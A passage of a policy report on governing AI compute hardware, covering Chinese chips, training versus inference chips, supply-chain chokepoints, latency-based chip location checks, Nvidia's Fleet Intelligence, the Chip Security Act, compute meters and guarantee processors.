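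Training on Chinese chips is possible, but there is little evidence of how well it works. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. That many chips would supply enough computing power. If each did half as much useful work as an H100, the cluster could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, nine times the EU's threshold. Keeping all the chips working together for that long would be harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, which helps explain why Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia.

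Epoch expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, when Huawei's first Ascend chip with stacked logic layers is due. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that controls can preserve such a gap for long, citing Britain's failure to stop textile machinery from spreading during the Industrial Revolution. Their example is about whether a technology eventually spreads, so Epoch's detailed estimates of factories and memory are better evidence for the next few years, the period its forecast covers.

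### Recognising an AI chip

AI chips should become easier to tell from consumer products as they specialise, and the most powerful ones already have. Nvidia's top data-centre GPUs have used high-bandwidth memory (HBM) since 2016, while its gaming cards use a cheaper kind of graphics memory. Nvidia's B300 is rated at 1,100 watts, while a standard expansion card gets only about 300. TPUs and Trainium chips sit in data-centre servers, so an inspector who found thousands of them could rule out gaming as their purpose.

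The distinction is weaker for less powerful products. Some of Nvidia's data-centre cards use the same designs and memory type as its gaming cards. Huawei's 950PR, which it makes in the hundreds of thousands, probably uses memory similar to that in phones, so an authority that looked only for high-bandwidth memory would miss it.

The distinction between AI chips and other chips is even weaker at the factory, where phone processors and AI chips can come from the same production lines. A rule written for one can therefore affect the other. In November 2026, BIS closed a route that let foundries and packaging companies certify for themselves that a Chinese designer's advanced chip did not need a licence. ChinaTalk cites a report that TSMC and Samsung then began to pause shipments to phone makers such as Xiaomi, as well as to ByteDance and Baidu.

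### Separate rules for training and inference chips

If some chips could only run models, a government might let companies sell them freely and restrict those that can also train models. Chips that store weights in SRAM, such as Groq's, come closest to this, because training on them would be so wasteful that nobody has to forbid it. Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes as much memory as 14 H100s have, and matching that would take nearly 4,900 of Groq's chips.

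Prefill chips are bad candidates for lighter rules, even though companies sell them for inference. Initial training, like prefill, depends mainly on arithmetic, so a chip with slow memory can still do much of that work. Huawei's two versions of the 950 share their computing silicon, so a rule that allowed one as an "inference chip" would allow almost all of the other's arithmetic capacity.

Most of the world's AI computing power is in chips that can do both training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, whereas research had the larger share in 2024. A developer can make that change without buying different chips. Reinforcement learning makes training and inference even harder to separate, because a chip built for decoding can generate a model's practice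 attempts while other chips adjust the weights.

A rule for inference chips would also need a different measure from TPP. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a new index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. An authority that counted only arithmetic would have missed much of the growth. Separate rules are possible in principle for the most specialised decoding chips, but there is no evidence yet that they would work for the chips most developers use.

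### More designers, but the same few factories

Nvidia still leads by a wide margin. Epoch AI attributes more than 66 percent of the AI computing power in use at the end of 2025 to its chips, although it sold only about half of the units. The shares of new shipments were similar. In H100-equivalents, Voronoi's *Ranked* gives these figures for the last quarter of 2025:

| Designer | Computing power shipped (H100-equivalents) | Share |
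|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

These figures are estimates. Epoch AI, whose *AI Chip Sales* uses the same unit, is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon. The table leaves out Cambricon, Intel, Groq and Cerebras, as well as Microsoft, Meta and Tesla, which have designed their own chips. A regulator that wanted a new feature in every AI chip would have to deal with at least a dozen designers, though two of them supply nearly 90 percent of the computing power in the table.

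Designers that keep their chips cause a different problem. Export controls apply when someone ships a chip abroad, and a TPU that goes from the factory to Google's own American data centre is never exported. The chip is easy to trace because one company designs, owns and operates it, but the government has to ask to learn about it. Google has recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers, which will make them more like Nvidia's chips in this respect. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

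Chip designers still depend on a few suppliers. Google, Amazon and AMD rely on TSMC and ASML just as Nvidia does, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and HBM, rather than the supply of logic dies, limited AI chip production in 2025. A new designer therefore competes with Nvidia for the same packaging lines and memory. An authority that can get records from TSMC and the three memory makers could count most new AI chips, whoever designed them.

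This claim has the strongest evidence of the four, although that evidence describes the present. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, which spreads production over more countries but keeps it in one company. China's separate supply chain is an exception, and it is growing from a small base. Barnett also considers a new way of making chips that would not need huge factories, but he thinks it is unlikely soon because manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. He expects new chips to remain much easier to track than those already sold.

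### Designs that avoid the scarce parts

Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) work only if buyers need HBM, and Huawei's 950PR chip is the best evidence that they sometimes don't. Epoch AI assumes, based on a press report, that Huawei will make 750,000 of these chips in 2026. Each counts as half an H100, so they account for about 380,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents in Huawei's output that year. If Huawei didn't have this design and could get no more HBM, its output would be about 500,000. The 950PR's memory probably comes from CXMT, a Chinese company, so foreign suppliers have little control over it.

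HBM controls still limit Huawei, because a chip with less than half of the H100's bandwidth generates text slowly. Huawei can use the 950PR to process prompts and save its HBM for the 950DT, but agents and reasoning models generate a lot of text. The 950PR's memory type is inferred from its specifications, its timing and a picture that may show the chip.

China might be able to decode without HBM by copying Groq's approach, but this is more speculative. Groq's first chip used a 14-nanometre process, which is older than SMIC's best, and needed neither HBM nor the packaging that goes with it. But using SRAM in place of scarce HBM takes large amounts of processor silicon, and SMIC's advanced production is limited too. Foundries could once clear a chip for an unapproved designer if it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A chip with 30 billion transistors could store at most 625 megabytes,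 even if it were all SRAM. Holding a 70-billion-parameter model would take at least 112 of these chips, and the largest open models, which need about a terabyte, would take 1,600. The true numbers would be higher, because each chip would also need room for arithmetic circuits.

Such a system might still make sense for a government that cared more about independence than cost. Huawei appears to have chosen otherwise, since its published plans raise memory bandwidth from 4 terabytes per second on the 950DT to 14.4 on the Ascend 970 at the end of 2028, which would be very hard to reach without HBM.

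## Chips that can report where they are

Better algorithms, distributed training and a wider choice of chips tend to make computing power harder to govern, but new hardware that verifies a chip's location could make it easier. When Reuel and colleagues wrote, nobody had a reliable way to tell where an exported chip was or who owned it, so export controls depended on paperwork and occasional inspections. Cloud customers could also use location verification to check that their data stays in countries where the law allows it to be processed.

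### How a delay limits distance

The best-developed method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A chipmaker or regulator sets up a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known place. The landmark sends the chip an unpredictable random number, called a challenge, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. The landmark then checks the signature and records how long the reply took.

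Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the chip's answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It is usually much closer, because cables follow indirect routes and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond lost this way adds 100 kilometres to the limit. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious operator would assume that speed and set the limit at 1,500 kilometres.

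Even the looser limit can be useful. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets an answer in 10 milliseconds from a chip whose owner says it is in Johor, just across the strait. The chip can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, or on the mainland, which is further. But it could be in Sumatra instead of Johor, and a single landmark would be little help in checking whether a chip is at a data centre in northern Vietnam or across the nearby border in China. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes software that estimates the most likely position from such measurements, but cautions that the measurements are not sufficient on their own.

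A slow answer doesn't show whether the chip is far away or the network is busy. A rule therefore has to put the burden of proof on the owner, for example by requiring an inspection when a chip has not shown for some time that it is inside the permitted area. A device that reports a false position still can't make its signal travel faster than light, and Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers delays harder to fake than satellite positions, radio tags or internet addresses.

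Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an evader could still interfere with this method by lengthening the delay to hide a chip's location, shortening it with unusually fast connections, or taking control of a landmark. A longer delay can't make a chip look closer, and a shorter one can mislead only an operator who estimates distance from typical internet speeds rather than the physical limit. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a registry that assigns each chip to a site, and dense networks of landmarks near countries where the risk of diversion is high.

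The signature proves that something holding a particular key answered this challenge. If the maker recorded which key went into which chip, and the key has stayed secret, this identifies the chip. Without a signature, any computer near the landmark could answer. But the signature doesn't show who is using the chip or for what. A chip in Malaysia can serve a customer in Shanghai, which is why the United States needed a separate rule on rented compute. The method also can't locate a chip until someone has installed and connected it, so if a shipment disappears on the way, the only sign is that its chips never report.

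### What chips can already do

Much of the hardware needed exists because of confidential computing, a set of features that let customers use a cloud company's chips without the company being able to read their data. Nvidia builds secret keys into each H100 at the factory. The chip checks that its firmware has a valid signature before it starts, and it can issue a signed report on its identity and software, a process called attestation. A location check can reuse these features. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a rudimentary version already works on H100s.

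The same features are less suited to checking what a chip computes. Ansari's April 2026 survey of hardware for governance reported that they did not yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support such jobs. They were also designed to protect cloud customers from one another, not to withstand an owner who can open the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably not secure enough, so a robust system might need new chips.

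Nvidia introduced its own product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, mainly as a tool for managing data centres. It estimates chips' locations partly from network delays. Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that customers install and run the software themselves, that anyone can inspect its code, and that it cannot switch a chip off. Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it.

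Nvidia has since made enrolment harder to decline. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November 2026 that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery, but has not said what happens to customers who refuse.

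The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, less than 2 percent of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no deadline for the new requirement. The software runs on Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but provides cryptographic attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Its evidence about the identity of older chips is therefore weaker. Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer, so an authority would normally learn a chip's position when the customer presents the data at an audit.

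Alphabet, Google's parent company, may have had something similar for longer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report, based on two sources, that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to protect them from theft.

### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would make some of this a legal requirement. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025. One of its sponsors, Bill Foster, had planned a stricter law that would also have stopped chips without a valid export licence from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*.

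The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a milder version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. This version requires neither tracking technology nor a remote off-switch, and the Commerce Department could waive some rules if they threatened US competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Chipmakers would have to tell the government about credible signs of diversion, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports.

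The central provision gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The department can choose among several kinds, including periodic inspections, so the Act could take effect without any chip reporting its location. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects that an owner who can predict an inspection can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Avellar and Grunewald show that inspectors can be deceived even during a visit. In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors alleged that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels, so inspectors also need to check that the equipment runs.

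Chipmakers opposed the bill on technical grounds. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replied that this objection was circular, because the industry wanted proof from worldwide use before it would allow such use. Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence than either side's statements, because Nvidia could hardly require location software from its customers if the basic idea were infeasible.

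In early December 2026, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

The Act would apply only to chips that go abroad. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about a tenth in China, including chips that China made. The Act would help enforce export controls, but it would not give anyone a count of the world's AI chips.

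### Meters and guarantee processors

Knowing where a chip is does not reveal how much training it has done. Ansari's April survey covers 20 hardware mechanisms, a different set from the 20 in his later study of inference, and rates how close each is to use. The table gives examples:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
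| Near-term, needing only engineering | Location checks in software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Compute meters on the chip, proof of training, guarantee processors, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve, networking limits built into chips |

(For proof of training, a developer saves copies of the model during the run, so that an inspector can repeat parts of the work and compare the results.)

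These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chipmakers may have made more progress than they have made public. Avellar and Grunewald expect location checks to take roughly a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* gives two to four years. The estimates may differ mainly in how resistant to cheating the checks are meant to be, since basic location-checking software is already on sale.

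A compute meter would count the operations a chip performs, so a regulator could check a developer's claim to have stayed below a legal threshold. The cheapest version would use the performance counters already on chips like the H100. Ansari considers it the weakest, because engineers designed the counters for finding faults and anyone who controls the firmware can access them.

In a more secure design by the researcher James Petrie, thousands of small circuits across the chip each hold a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes. When a circuit's allowance runs out, it stops an essential part of the chip until someone supplies a new signed licence. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that each circuit would need more than 40,000 once designers add protection against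 attacks.

Adding up the meters' counts is a separate problem. A training run at the EU threshold would occupy about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, and each chip would have its own meter. An inspector would need to know which chips had worked together and avoid counting anything twice.

Petrie and colleagues propose a guarantee processor, a second, smaller processor that shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and handles everything that goes in or out. Because it handles the traffic between chips, it could track the total computation used in a training run. It could also record a digital fingerprint of the training data, or certify that the chips did not perform a certain kind of work. If someone broke the seal, it would erase its secret keys and could disable the chip permanently. It could also run location checks, with perhaps less than a year of extra work.

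Nobody has published a working prototype or measured how much routing all of a chip's traffic through another processor would slow it down. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but accept that early ones "may need to compromise on security". Ansari thinks the security can be imperfect. He argues that cheating only has to cost companies and criminals more than complying, while cheating by states has to leave traces that an inspector can find. A state laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but probably not thousands. He sees a greater danger in tampering at the design stage or in the factory, which could affect every chip in a production run.

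### Waiting for new chips to replace old ones

Meters and guarantee processors require new chips, so they can spread only as fast as people buy those chips. Ansari uses 2024 estimates by Aarne and colleagues, who expect such mechanisms to take 18 months to 4 years to develop and about 4 more years to become widespread enough, or about five and a half to eight years in total. He fears that by about 2032, though possibly not until 2036, advanced chipmaking may have spread to so many countries that nobody can impose a feature on most new chips.

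The growth of the chip stock could shorten the second stage. If installed AI compute grows by a factor g each year and no chips retire, the share sold in the last n years is

1 − 1/gⁿ

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, reports that capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90 percent interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. At 3.3x a year, chips from the latest year make up 70 percent of all installed compute (1 − 1/3.3), and chips from the last two years make up 91 percent.

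That rate now looks too high for a forecast. Epoch fitted it to quarterly sales that included the surge of 2023, and since 2024 the compute sold each quarter has grown by only about 2.5x a year. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. The table shows the share of installed compute with a new feature if every chip sold after a certain date has it:

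| Years after the date | Growth of 2.5x a year | Growth of 3.3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 91% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% |
| 4 | 97% | 99% |

If 90 percent coverage is enough, the wait at the slower rate drops from four years to about two and a half, and the whole process would take between four and six and a half years. Turnover this fast is plausible. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the B300 already brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100's share had fallen below 10 percent.

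The older chips would still exist, however. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and annual growth of 2.5x would bring the total to 50 million by the end of 2026. If every chip sold from January 2027 had a meter, 84 percent of the world's AI compute would be metered by January 2029, but the 50 million H100-equivalents sold earlier would still have no meters. One percent of them would be enough for a training run three times the size of Grok 4's.

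January 2027 is also much too early for a feature that nobody has built. If the stock of compute keeps growing 2.5x a year, it will reach about 200 million H100-equivalents after 18 months of development and about 2 billion after four years, though power shortages may well prevent the higher figure. Fast growth quickly raises the share of compute with meters once they are on sale, but it also means that each year of delay leaves far more compute without them.

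Old chips without meters will not wear out soon. Avellar and Grunewald cite a US supercomputing centre that replaced only about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs each year because of faults. Owners will switch off old chips long before they wear out, to save power and space, but some will sell them instead of scrapping them. Anyone who wants to avoid a meter has a reason to buy these chips, and better algorithms let the chips do more each year.

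Location checks can partly avoid the wait, because a software update can add them to installed chips whose owners cooperate. For other chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests. An authority would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If 5 percent of an owner's chips were missing, 60 requests would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. The registry doesn't exist yet, and embassies would need trained staff and secure storage.

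### Objections and replies

Nvidia has objected most strongly to mechanisms that can disable a chip. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too. This is a good argument against remote off-switches, since one stolen key might stop many customers' chips at once. It is much weaker against a location check, which only requires the chip to sign a number. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft Chip Security Act did not mandate kill switches, required the Commerce Department to ensure that mandated mechanisms created no new vulnerabilities, and postponed more invasive measures until after a study.

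Cost is a weak objection to location checks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari estimates less than $1 million in total over several years, although both estimates rely on the same 2024 study. Spread over Nvidia's output for 2026, even the highest figure is about $2 a chip. Nobody has a comparable estimate for guarantee processors, whose main drawback may be lost performance.

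Privacy depends on what the chip discloses. The location of a large data centre is rarely a secret, and inspectors could visit sites that stay offline for security. A guarantee processor, however, would have access to every instruction and all the data. Its designers want it to publish only a conclusion, such as that a total is below the legal limit, but the owner would have to trust that it sends nothing else. They recommend open-source designs so that outsiders can check this. Ansari still expects a trade-off, because more privacy usually leaves an inspector with weaker evidence.

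Better engineering can't remove the objection about sovereignty. A government that could disable chips in other countries would have power over their hospitals, banks and armed forces as well as their AI developers. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with the consent of its members and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Petrie and colleagues suggest that important decisions should need the approval of all or most of a group of governments, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. Location checks are easier to accept, and two rivals could use them to verify an agreement between them.

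Buyers who dislike these features may turn to other suppliers, though they have few alternatives for now because Chinese chipmakers can't meet existing demand. Belfield proposes that all the countries in the advanced chip supply chain adopt the same requirements, so that a buyer couldn't avoid them by switching from one American designer to another. China could still sell chips without these features once it can make enough. The most intrusive features are the most likely to drive customers away. A buyer has little reason to accept a slower chip just to avoid a location check, but a government might accept one to avoid an off-switch under foreign control.
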